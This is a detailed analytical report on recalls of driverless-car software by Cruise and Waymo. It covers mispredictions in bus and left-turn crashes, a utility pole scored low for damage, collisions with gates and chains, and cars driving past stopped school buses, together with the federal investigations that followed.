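Cruise had already recalled its software once for a wrong prediction. On June 3, 2022, one of its driverless cars was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a head-on collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the intersection. The other vehicle went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Shepardson (2022) reported that the crash injured two people.

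The police found the other driver most at fault, and Cruise argued that its car had chosen the lesser of two risks. NHTSA suggested that the company file a recall report anyway, and Cruise agreed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covered 80 vehicles. Before updating the software, Cruise stopped its cars from making such left turns and reduced the area where they drove. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have taken a different path and avoided the collision.

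In both Cruise crashes, the software relied for too long on a reasonable assumption about another vehicle. A vehicle in a right-turn lane usually turns right, and the rear of a bus usually follows the front. The two failures otherwise differed. In 2022 the other vehicle was in view, and its driver was speeding and broke the lane rules. It hit the Cruise car because the Cruise car had braked. In 2023 the bus driver did nothing wrong, and the Cruise car braked too late to avoid hitting the bus. A fix for left turns would not have revealed an error in tracking a hidden section of a bus.

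### Was the bus collision "singular"?

In its recall report, Cruise called the bus collision a "singular incident", the same phrase it had used for the left-turn crash about seven months earlier. The table lists both crashes alongside the Google collision.

| | Google, 2016 | Cruise, 2022 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle | Articulated bus | Oncoming vehicle | Articulated bus |
| Prediction | It would yield | It would turn right | It would keep moving |
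| What it did | Kept moving | Went straight | Slowed and stopped |
| Did a hidden section matter? | No | No | Yes |
| Human driver on board | Yes | No | No |

"Singular" is accurate for the specific fault. Neither earlier crash involved software that let the hidden part of a vehicle override the visible part, and Cruise knew of no other collision from this fault. But the bus collision was at least the third across the two companies to involve a wrong prediction about another road user. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists both Cruise crashes among accidents caused by faulty software. The list is a useful warning about software in general, but it does not show that anyone should have known about this particular defect.

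Cruise's evidence that such failures are rare is weaker than it appears. The company said its cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver by the time of the crash. But the faulty software had been in use only since January 12, 70 days before the crash, and miles driven with earlier software don't show how often it would fail. Cruise did not report how many of the million miles were driven with the faulty software. Even if all of them were, a single collision in a million miles would be compatible with a true rate between one in about 180,000 miles and one in 40 million. For the left-turn crash, Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, though few of those turns can have involved a speeding vehicle in a turn-only lane.

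The car's sensors had an unobstructed view of the bus's rear, but its software based its prediction of the bus's movement on the front. Many people would have ruled out such a crash beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (Koopman, 2023), a presentation by an engineering professor, contrasted the belief that a car with lidar, cameras and radar "would never rear-end a city bus" with the software defects that appeared after deployment. Cruise had a similar expectation, writing that its cars should not run into the back of a city bus "under any conditions".

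Other problems between Cruise cars and public transport were known by then. Guzman (2023), in *Cruise's recent recall shows how AVs could affect buses and other*, reported that the city had received almost 100 reports of incidents with Cruise vehicles by late 2022, most of them in areas with buses, light rail or streetcars. In early 2023 a Cruise car carrying Associated Press reporters briefly held up an oncoming bus. Such incidents are a reason to test more carefully around buses, but getting in a bus's way is a different problem from failing to notice one braking.

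## The utility pole in a Phoenix alley, and collisions with gates and chains

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car drove into a utility pole in Phoenix. Unlike the crashes with the pickup truck and the bus, this one did not result from the software wrongly predicting an object's movement. Waymo's perception system had detected the pole but had given it a low "damage score", which affects whether the car avoids an object. The company filed recall 24E-049 over the crash that June. By then NHTSA was already investigating collisions between Waymo cars and gates or chains, which led to another recall, 25E-034, in May 2025.

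### The crash in the alley

The car, an empty Jaguar I-Pace, was driving to pick up a passenger through an alley with wooden poles on both sides. According to Wessling's *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (2024), the poles stood level with the road rather than on a curb, and yellow stripes on both sides marked the path for vehicles. Late in the morning, in clear weather, the car began to pull over and its front hit a pole on the right. Waymo's *Report 30270-7794* (2024), the company's crash report to NHTSA, gives the speed as 8 mph. The car needed a tow.

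The woman waiting for the car heard the impact, according to Hope's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (2024). Waymo sent her a second car, which took the same route and got stuck behind the first.

A car travelling at 8 mph can stop in about 2 metres with fairly gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared. The pole was presumably in the sensors' view from much farther away, so the car could have stopped in time if its software had treated the pole as something to avoid.

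In its recall report, Waymo gave four conditions for such a collision, all of which had to hold at once:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between the pole and the surface where the car could drive.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
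4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and keep clear.

The second condition implies that the perception system had detected the pole, since it can only score objects it has detected. It is unclear whether the system also recognized the object as a utility pole.

The fourth condition suggests that Waymo's cars may sometimes have avoided poles by luck. If a trash bin stood beside a pole, a car steering around the bin would have missed the pole too, and nobody would have noticed that the pole's score was wrong.

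### Why a car has to rank objects by the harm of hitting them

Streets are full of things that a car can safely hit, such as plastic bags, dry leaves and overhanging twigs. A car that stopped for all of them would travel slowly and surprise the drivers behind it. Its software must therefore estimate how much harm a collision would do, so that it can drive through a drifting bag but stop for a post. This is sometimes hard even when the perception system labels the object correctly, since a cardboard box, for example, may be empty or full of floor tiles.

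Stopping for a harmless object and hitting a solid one do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a needless stop in an alley does 1 unit of harm, in lost time and annoyance, and hitting a post there does 500. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance that an object is solid exceeds 1 in 500. On a freeway, braking hard for a plastic bag could cause the vehicle behind to run into the robotaxi. If that braking does 500 units of harm and hitting a post at freeway speed does 5,000, the software should brake hard only when the chance that the object is solid exceeds 1 in 10.

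The car should therefore treat the same doubtful object differently in the two places. At 8 mph in an alley, stopping would have had almost no downside for the Waymo car. If the damage score was fixed for each object, and engineers had set it to prevent needless braking on busy roads, the car would have braked for too few objects in the alley. Waymo has not published how it calculates the score, whether speed affects it, or whether "damage" means harm to the car, to the object or to people.

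A blog post on the safety of automated driving, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests a simpler explanation. The software may have correctly recognized the utility pole, but a setting may have marked utility poles as acceptable to hit, so every utility pole in every city would have had the same low score. The post describes this as partly speculation.

Waymo's four conditions do not rule out a low score set for all poles, but they fit better with a score that varied from pole to pole. Waymo described the low score as a condition of the particular object, which would be an odd way to describe a setting for all poles. The software might, for example, have confused this pole with a tall, thin plant. Waymo entered "not reported" for the cause of the defect, as it had in the recall for the towed pickup.

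### How the map and perception were meant to cover for each other

A hard road edge is an entry in Waymo's map. Waymo's filing does not define the term, but the entry presumably marks a line the car must not cross, such as a curb or a wall. The yellow stripes in the alley could not mark such a limit, because a car often has to cross a painted line to pull over.

Most utility poles in a city stand behind a curb. Where the map shows that curb as a hard edge, the planner does not choose a path through the pole, whatever the pole's damage score. Perception protects the car where the map is incomplete or out of date, for example when a crew has put up a post since Waymo mapped the street.

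This arrangement also hides errors, because a car could give thousands of poles the wrong score and never hit one if the curb in the map kept it away. The production dates in the recall start on March 17, 2022. If all the software from then on had the weakness, Waymo's cars drove with it for 26 months before this crash.

Two layers of protection also provide less safety than they appear to if they tend to fail in the same places. Suppose the software gives one pole in 100 too low a score, and the map lacks a hard edge at one pole in 1,000. If the two errors were independent, both would occur at one pole in 100,000. But missing edges are not spread evenly over a city. In an alley where the map has no hard edges, the car is unprotected at one pole in 100.

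The Phoenix alley had no curb at the poles, and its whole surface was drivable except for the poles themselves. Without a curb, the usual reason to draw a hard edge in the map was missing, and cars could reach the poles. A car going straight down the middle would probably have passed every pole safely, which is also the guess in *the waymo utility pole crash*, but this car was pulling over towards the side, where the poles were. Alleys also tend to have fewer parked cars than streets, so parked cars were less likely to keep it away from the poles.

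*the waymo utility pole crash* asks how reviews, simulation and road testing could have missed the low damage score, and argues that testing has to cover unusual modes of driving such as pulling over. The map may be part of the answer, because on an ordinary street its hard edges keep the car away from poles even when the score is wrong, so a test there wouldn't reveal the error. Engineers could have exposed it by deleting the hard edges from the map in a simulator and checking whether the car still avoided the poles. They could also have inspected the damage scores directly.

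### Why the remedy changed both the software and the map

The day after the crash, a Waymo safety committee began overseeing two corrections. One was a software update to improve the car's response to poles and "pole-like permanent objects". The other added a hard road edge to the map between such objects and the driveable surface. According to NHTSA, Waymo had repaired all 672 cars by June 6.

Neither correction would have been enough alone. An edge in the map keeps the car away from a known pole whatever its damage score, but it doesn't help with a pole that the mapmakers missed or that went up later. Better scoring applies to any pole the sensors can detect, but it relies on perception estimates, some of which will be wrong. The map change also has a small drawback, since each new edge leaves less room for pulling over.

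*the waymo utility pole crash* says there was no mapping error and that changing the map was only a workaround. Waymo's account contradicts the first claim. The company wrote that the map updates were meant to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that it had not met them in the alley. A spokesperson also told Wessling that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". But the post is right that the software error was more serious. A driverless car will always meet some objects that are not in its map, and it should not drive into a wooden pole just because the map has no line in front of it.

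### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

Waymo's cars had also been hitting roadway barriers since at least December 2022. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". The recall applies to 1,212 vehicles with software older than the November 7, 2024 release. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reported that the fleet had grown to more than 1,500 vehicles by the time of the filing, but cars added after the update presumably never ran the old software.

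NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven of the 16 collisions, which occurred between December 4, 2022, and April 25, 2024, before the pole crash. Waymo later told the agency about the other nine, which occurred between February 28 and December 11, 2024. At least eight of the 16 therefore happened before the pole crash, and at least one happened after Waymo had finished repairing its cars for the pole recall. None of the collisions injured anyone.

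In the earliest case, a car in a Phoenix parking lot slowed for a barrier arm, then drove on and pushed it open, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-4363* (2022). The report gives a speed of 11 mph, and the collision left a vehicle needing a tow. Because the car slowed first, its sensors had almost certainly detected the arm.

Closing gates caused at least two of the collisions that NHTSA asked about. Waymo's *Report 30270-6561* (2023) describes a car that was leaving a Phoenix high school's parking lot at 19 mph when its side mirror and sensors touched a closing automatic gate. In Waymo's *Report 30270-7308* (2024), the right side of a car in Los Angeles touched a gate that had just started to close. Waymo's *Report 30270-9192* describes an April 2024 collision in Paradise Valley, Arizona. A Waymo car had stopped outside a gate, which opened for an SUV coming from the other side, and the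 gate arm and the Waymo car then collided.

Waymo cars also hit chains. In November 2023, one in Tempe, near Phoenix, drove into a chain that closed off part of a parking lot, at 2 mph according to Waymo's *Report 30270-6838* (2023). In May 2024, the same month as the pole crash, another turned into a parking lot at Arizona State University and hit a chain hanging across the entrance, at 3 mph according to *Report 30270-7936* (2024).

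Waymo attributed all 16 collisions either to how its system detected the barrier or to how the system then responded. That explanation is broad, covering almost everything that happens between the sensors and the brakes. Waymo also wrote that it had already identified such barriers as "an area for improvement" through its own safety processes, and that it was working on updates when NHTSA's investigation began. The company therefore knew of a general weakness with barriers before the pole crash, though it gave no sign that it knew a pole could get a low damage score.

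The remedy was a software update that Waymo had finished installing in every car more than four months before it filed the recall. Waymo claimed only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last of the 16 collisions happened while Waymo was still rolling out the update, and Waymo did not say whether the car involved already had it.

### NHTSA's investigation

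NHTSA opened its investigation on May 13, 2024, eight days before the pole crash. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and no injuries. In each incident, the Waymo car either was the only vehicle being driven in a collision or appeared to break a traffic law. Some of the cars hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. In some cases a test driver was in the car and the driving system disengaged moments before the incident.

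Ten days later, NHTSA added nine incidents in its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). The last was the pole crash, for which the agency cited an online video because it did not yet have a crash report number. In another, a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane while following a trailer carrying a tree. The agency wrote that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It asked Waymo to explain the system's decisions in each case and to supply video with the car's planned path drawn in.

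NHTSA sent a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), on June 11, the day after Waymo filed the pole recall. NHTSA asked about the limits of maps, including how Waymo chooses which private properties to map, how its cars detect gated properties and determine whether they may enter, and how it handles barriers that someone moves after the mapping. The agency also asked how the system handles normally stationary objects that are moving, such as a load on a trailer.

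NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* says the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury. These totals are much larger than Waymo's 16 because the investigation also covered construction zones, traffic signals and other behaviour, so they do not show how often Waymo's cars hit stationary objects.

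### Chains after the update

Waymo's cars hit at least three more chains in the spring of 2025, when the whole fleet had the new software. In April, a car turning right into a Tempe parking lot hit a metal chain across the entrance at 2 mph (Waymo, *Report 30270-10631*, 2025). Another car hit a chain at a Phoenix parking lot at 5 mph that month, but Waymo didn't learn of the damage to the chain until June 26 (Waymo, *Report 30270-11297*, 2025). In May, a car going 4 mph hit a hanging chain inside a Tempe parking lot (Waymo, *Report 30270-10891*, 2025).

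These collisions show that the update did not fully solve the problem, but they are compatible with Waymo's more modest claim. At least 11 of the 16 earlier collisions happened in 2024, or between four and five every five months. Three in the first five months of 2025 would be an improvement, and a larger one per mile, since the fleet was growing quickly. But the evidence is thin, because crash reports may describe other collisions in different words, and the delay in Phoenix suggests that Waymo never records some contacts with chains.

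NHTSA had probably received reports on at least two of the three when it closed its investigation. It presumably considered a few low-speed contacts with chains too minor to justify keeping the case open.

Waymo's cars have since touched other thin objects. In November 2025, a car travelling at 30 mph in Los Angeles hit a wire that hung low across the road, tied to a utility pole at one end and held up by a pedestrian at the other, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-13096*. Waymo's *Report 30270-14828*, from April 2026, describes a car in San Francisco that slowed and steered left for a fallen utility line but still touched it. A human driver might easily have failed to see the wire in Los Angeles. The San Francisco car had detected the line, so its error was more like that of the car that slowed for the barrier arm and then drove through it.

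### Do the pole, the gates and the chains share a cause?

The individual crashes in the two recalls have less in common than NHTSA's short descriptions suggest. In June 2024 the agency wrote that Waymo's system "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object", and in *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) it wrote that the software could cause collisions with barriers "such as chains and gates".

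| Object | What the car did | Was the object moving? | Could a permanent edge in the map have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, May 2024 | Pulled over into it | No | Yes |
| Barrier arm, December 2022 | Slowed, then drove on through it | No | No, because cars have to pass when the arm is up |
| Automatic gates, October 2023 and February 2024 | Drove past as the gate was closing | Yes | No, because cars have to pass when the gate is open |
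| Chains, 2023 to 2025 | Drove into a closed entrance or section of a parking lot | No | Only where the chain never comes down |

The closing gates have the weakest connection with the pole, because to avoid one the software has to predict where the gate will be when the car reaches it. A low damage score is possible for the barrier arm, since the arm was stationary and the car reacted to it. But the software may instead have predicted that the arm would rise, as such arms usually do when a car approaches.

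The chain collisions are the most likely to share the fault behind the pole collision, but chains are also much harder to detect than poles. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres, so a tight chain 1 cm thick can lie between two of them. A pole 3 metres high would cross about 85 beams at that distance. A car could therefore fail to detect a chain that it would otherwise have avoided.

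Distance does not fully explain the collisions with chains, though. The cars were travelling at 2 to 5 mph and could have stopped in less than a metre. At 2 metres, the beams in this example are only 0.7 cm apart, too close together to miss the chain. Either the sensors had trouble with objects so close to the car, or the software detected the chains but rated them as not worth stopping for. The second explanation would closely resemble the low damage score given to the pole, and it is consistent with Waymo's broad wording.

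The timing is weak evidence against a single shared cause. The software update for poles reached every car by early June 2024, but a barrier collision still occurred that December. If one faulty score had caused all these collisions, correcting it for poles should also have drawn attention to chains and gates. But the correction may have been narrow, since Waymo described it as an update for poles and similar permanent objects.

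The stationary cases are all connected more weakly, in that the map allowed the car to drive where an object blocked the way, and the car then depended on perception and planning to stop. For the pole, Waymo could restore the map's protection by adding an edge. It cannot do that at the entrance to a parking lot that is open during the day and chained at night, which probably explains why Waymo changed only the software in the second recall.

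The earlier collisions showed that Waymo's cars could drive into stationary objects in plain view, but they did not reveal the specific fault behind the collision in the alley. An engineer investigating the collisions with closing gates would have had no reason to check the damage scores of utility poles. An engineer investigating the November 2023 collision with a chain in Tempe might have had one, if they found that the car had detected the chain and driven on.

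## The software release that made Waymo cars drive on past stopped school buses

The Waymo cars in the school-bus recall slowed or stopped for the buses, as the law requires, but then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, this began with a software release on August 20, 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, which triggered an older feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses.

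### What drivers must do around a school bus

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm, which the bus driver uses while children get on or off. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires drivers coming from either direction to stop before reaching a bus that shows this signal. They may go on only when the bus starts moving, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the lights and stop sign are no longer in use. Georgia's rule, reproduced in Justia's *Duty of driver of vehicle meeting or overtaking school bus* (2023), is nearly the same but has no exception for a signal from the bus driver.

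Both states make an exception for divided roads. In Georgia, a driver need not stop for a bus on the other side of a grass median, an unpaved strip or a physical barrier. Texas exempts drivers separated from the bus by a barrier or an intervening space. A left-turn lane between the two directions does not count as a division, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety notice *DPS Reminds Drivers of Traffic Dangers Associated with New School Year*.

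A 2018 Georgia law let drivers pass a stopped school bus if a turn lane separated them from it. The state's school superintendent, Richard Woods, objected that the change could endanger students, as School Transportation News' *New Georgia Law Changes Definition of Illegal School Bus Passing* reported. Heath's *Senate Bill 25* removed the exception in 2019. For some months, drivers in Atlanta could therefore legally pass a bus that they would have had to stop for in Austin.

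The table applies the current rules of both states to a few situations.

| Where the bus has stopped | Red lights | Does school-bus law require a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the driver's own direction | Flashing | Yes |
| Facing the driver, on an undivided street | Flashing | Yes |
| Facing the driver, across a left-turn lane | Flashing | Yes |
| Facing the driver, across a grass median | Flashing | No |
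| At a railway crossing, with no children getting on or off | Off | No |

Software that only recognizes school buses would therefore get some of these cases wrong. The software also has to read the lights and the stop arm, which is hard because a single camera image can catch a flashing light between flashes. It also has to determine what separates the two directions of traffic, and Waymo's map probably helps with that.

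The car must then keep checking the signals for as long as it waits. A loading stop may last a minute or more if a child is slow or uses a wheelchair, and the driver's duty stays the same throughout. The cars in this recall drove on when they should still have been waiting.

### From waiting to driving on

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from impeding what the company calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For example, if a robotaxi and a bus meet on a street that parked cars have narrowed to one lane, one has to move out of the way, and a robotaxi that just waits could delay everyone on the bus.

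In its recall report, Waymo described how this feature could lead a car past a school bus. The sequence has five steps:

1. The car slows or stops for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car yields, its software predicts what the bus and the other road users around it intend to do.
3. From that prediction, the software determines that the car may be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
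4. The older feature favours moving, so that the car stops impeding the other vehicle.
5. The car drives on, although the bus is still showing its signal.

The August release changed the second step. Waymo wrote that the release included "changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents", meaning other road users. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was impeding a priority vehicle. The feature in the fourth step was already in the software, but according to Waymo it had not produced this behaviour until it received the new predictions.

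Waymo did not explain what the new method predicted. It may have predicted that the school bus would pull away sooner than it did. A bus stopped at the roadside usually pulls away, and a car near its front would then be in its path. But both states' laws refer to a bus that has resumed moving, so a prediction that it is about to move does not meet that condition.

### Which rule should have come first

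The car can break the law even if every part of this sequence works correctly. Suppose a Waymo car has stopped for a school bus, and a city bus stops behind it. The software correctly predicts that the city bus driver wants to continue straight ahead, and correctly determines that the Waymo car is in the way. Moving on to let a bus through would be considerate on most streets, but here it is illegal because the city bus has to wait for the school bus too.

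The error in this example is putting the need to stay out of another vehicle's way ahead of the duty to remain stopped. Neither Texas nor Georgia law lists being in a bus's way as a reason to drive on.

Some invented numbers show how such an error can stay hidden until a different part of the software changes. Suppose the planner gives each option a penalty and picks the option with the lower one. Driving past the school bus has a penalty of 8. Waiting has a penalty of 10 if the car is impeding a priority vehicle and 0 if it isn't, so the expected penalty for waiting is 10 times the estimated chance that the car is impeding one. With the old prediction method, that estimate is 20 percent while the car waits for the bus, so waiting has an expected penalty of 2 and the car stays. With the new method, the estimate is 90 percent, so the expected penalty rises to 9 and the car drives past the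 bus.

In this example the costs were wrong even in the old software, because a high enough estimate could have sent the car past the bus. But an engineer watching the old software would have seen the car wait properly. An engineer checking the new prediction method by itself might have found it more accurate on average than the old one, and approved it. The fault would show only in a test that combined the new predictions with the old costs and a school bus that stayed for a while.

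Waymo has not published how its planner weighs these factors, and the real software is certainly more complicated. The new predictions may also have been wrong in many cases. A bus loading children is not trying to move, so a waiting car cannot be impeding it. If the software treated waiting cars as obstacles to the bus, both its prediction and its order of priority were wrong.

The order of priority looks like what the safety standard ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification. The designers had apparently given the car two sensible rules without making sure that the right one took priority when they conflicted. The San Francisco bus collision involved a wrong prediction rather than a conflict between rules.

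Waymo says a wrong priority may also explain the 2026 recall over freeway construction zones. This suggests that conflicts between rules are a recurring problem, though it doesn't point to shared code, because the two recalls concern different roads and rules. Such conflicts are hard to test for because the number of pairs of rules grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and 100 rules make 4,950.

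### The Atlanta video and the federal investigation

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car without a safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It had also extended its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them.

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned briefly to the right to avoid the bus's front corner. It turned left across the front of the bus, passing the crossing control arm near students who were getting off. Then it turned further left and drove down the road past the whole left side of the bus, including the stop arm.

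That month, the local station WXIA-TV showed video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on October 17. At that point the agency had one media report and no reports of a crash or an injury.

NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, although one video is normally limited evidence about a fleet that the agency then estimated at roughly 2,000 cars. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA had also discussed the incident with the company.

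The reasoning is sound, because bystanders film only a small share of what robotaxis do, and a passing that reaches the television news is unlikely to be the only one. But mileage is a crude measure here, since most of those two million miles involve no school bus. The number of stopped buses that the cars meet would be far more useful, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car in its December letter.

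Events in Texas soon supported the agency's view. The Georgia incident led Austin's school district to review its bus camera recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars passing them. By November 20, the district had counted 19 cases since the school year began.

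The Atlanta school district counted six incidents from May onwards in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, so some apparently happened before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained video of all six and found that a Waymo car crossed a double yellow line at least three times.

### How Waymo traced the fault

Waymo's recall report begins with an event on September 22, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Nobody had issued a citation for the event, which Waymo found through its own fleet monitoring and later determined was the first known result of the fault. The report does not mention the television video or the federal investigation.

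The date is the same as that of the Atlanta incident, but the two may be different events. Waymo's report doesn't name a city. Its car slowed to 5 mph, whereas the car in NHTSA's description stopped, though a very slow car can look stopped. The Atlanta incident would fit the fault well, since a car waiting at the front corner of a bus could seem to be blocking it.

The new release had been in wide use for only about a week by then. It dates from August 20, but Waymo did not install it broadly until mid-September. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed why its cars were passing school buses more often than before, which led them to the fault. The report's wording implies that the cars had occasionally done this before the release, and an increase is harder to notice than a new behaviour.

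Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from incidents between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The cars passed stopped buses more often than the citations show, since Waymo's first known event brought no citation. The gap is probably much larger in places where buses have no cameras.

Cameras matter more for robotaxis than for ordinary cars because they let a city penalize an owner without identifying a driver. Austin mails its camera citations to the registered owner, in this case Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Georgia likewise imposes a $1,000 civil penalty on the owner when a bus camera records a violation. A driver whom police cite in person there can face up to 12 months in jail, but that penalty can't be applied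 to anyone when the car is driverless.

Waymo decided on October 30 to correct the fault with a hotfix, an update outside its usual release schedule. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed an appropriate fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo did not decide on a recall until December 2, after the hotfix had reached every car.

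Waymo's report does not mention the email, which may have influenced the decision to conduct a recall. According to the report, the company's Safety Board made that decision after reviewing information about the fault, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo did not publish the rates the board saw. Peña announced the recall in a statement late on December 5, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

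### What the remedy changed

Waymo wrote that the updated software does not prioritize moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the example with invented penalties, this would be like raising the penalty for driving past the bus from 8 units to 1,000. The penalty for waiting is at most 10 units, so the car would stay stopped whatever the system predicted.

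This is a better correction than going back to the old prediction method, which would have hidden the conflict again. A later change to the predictions could then have brought it back. With the right order of priority, the car should wait even when the prediction is wrong.

Waymo did not say whether it also changed the prediction method. If it didn't, the software may still sometimes wrongly predict that a car is impeding a bus. That error would no longer affect a car waiting for a school bus, but it could make a car move at the wrong moment elsewhere, such as at a busy city bus stop. The update also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

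The new priority takes effect only if the software registers that the bus is showing its signal. If perception misses the lights, or a remote assistance agent wrongly answers that they are off, nothing prompts the software to treat the bus differently from any other parked vehicle. An agent made that error in Austin in January 2026. The street had a left-turn lane but no median, according to the NTSB, so cars in both directions had to stop.

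NHTSA's investigation is broader than Waymo's recall, which concerns cars that slowed or stopped and then proceeded too early. The agency's December letter also covers cars that pass a bus while its stop arm is out, even if they never slowed down, and cars that pass as the arm begins to extend. NHTSA asked which criteria the system and its remote assistance agents use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus, and whether the approach differs from place to place. A complete answer to the last question would show how Waymo handles differences between state laws.

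### How much danger there was

Waymo said the fault caused no collisions. It accepted that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than staying stopped, but said the sensors and the functions for avoiding pedestrians and collisions kept working as the cars passed.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If Waymo cars passed stopped buses only 12 times, once for each citation, zero collisions would be consistent with a collision risk of more than one in five per passing, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 passings, the upper limit would be about 3 percent. Either risk would be unacceptable for children getting off a bus. The real risk was presumably far lower, but the collision record alone is not enough to establish that.

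Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo, describes the most worrying incident, in which a car drove past a stopped bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. The car then went through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law.

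Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes what is probably the same event, and adds that the car stopped briefly before proceeding, which matches the fault in the recall. It is unclear whether this incident is among Waymo's 12 citations. It happened after November 5, when Waymo had only begun to install the hotfix, so the car may still have been running the old software.

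Waymo's statement about its sensors could well be true in this case, since the car let the student cross in front of it and hit no one. But a car that avoids every pedestrian it detects can still be dangerous beside a school bus, because the bus hides children from the sensors, and another child could have been a few steps behind the student.

Suppose a car passes a stopped bus at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph), with 1.5 metres between the bus and the car's path. A child runs out from in front of the bus at 3 metres per second. The car's sensors can't detect the child until the child clears the corner of the bus, half a second before reaching the car's path. If the car is then 3.5 metres from the child's path and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on dry asphalt, it still hits the child at about 6 mph, and any delay in braking makes the impact harder.

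At 5 mph, the braking in this example would stop the car in only about 30 centimetres. Waymo reported that 5 mph was the lowest speed its car reached on September 22 before it proceeded, but did not say how fast the car was going when it passed the bus. FOX 7 Austin reported that in several of the Austin recordings, the cars kept accelerating past the buses while students were getting on and off.

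## School-bus passings before the faulty release and after the fix

The recalled fault cannot explain every school bus that Waymo cars drove past. The Atlanta school district's count of passings starts in May 2025, three months before the faulty release. Austin's bus cameras recorded further passings after November 17, when Waymo finished installing the fix, and Atlanta's count rose too. In at least one of the later cases, the car drove on because a remote assistance agent had wrongly told it that the bus was not showing its signals.

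### How the counts fit together

News reports give the number of passings in Austin as 12, 19, 20, 22, 23 and 24. Nearly all of these figures are correct for some date. The table lists the main ones in order, along with the counts from Atlanta and from Waymo.

| Counted up to | Place | Total | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Austin | 12 passings | School district |
| November 11, 2025 | Atlanta | 6 passings since May | School district |
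| November 14, 2025 | Austin | 19 passings | School district |
| November 14, 2025 | Not stated | 12 citations since September 25 | Waymo |
| December 1, 2025 | Austin | 20 passings | School district |
| December 19, 2025 | Austin | 23 passings | School district |
| January 12, 2026 | Austin | 24 passings | School district |
| Late January 2026 | Atlanta | 9 passings since May | School district |

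NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, citing local station KXAN, reported 12 passings by October and seven more by November 20. Austin ISD said five of the 19 happened after November 5. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation as of December 1. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* listed more passings on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, bringing the total to 24.

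The NTSB also mentions a passing on January 14. This was probably the 25th passing, since The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August.

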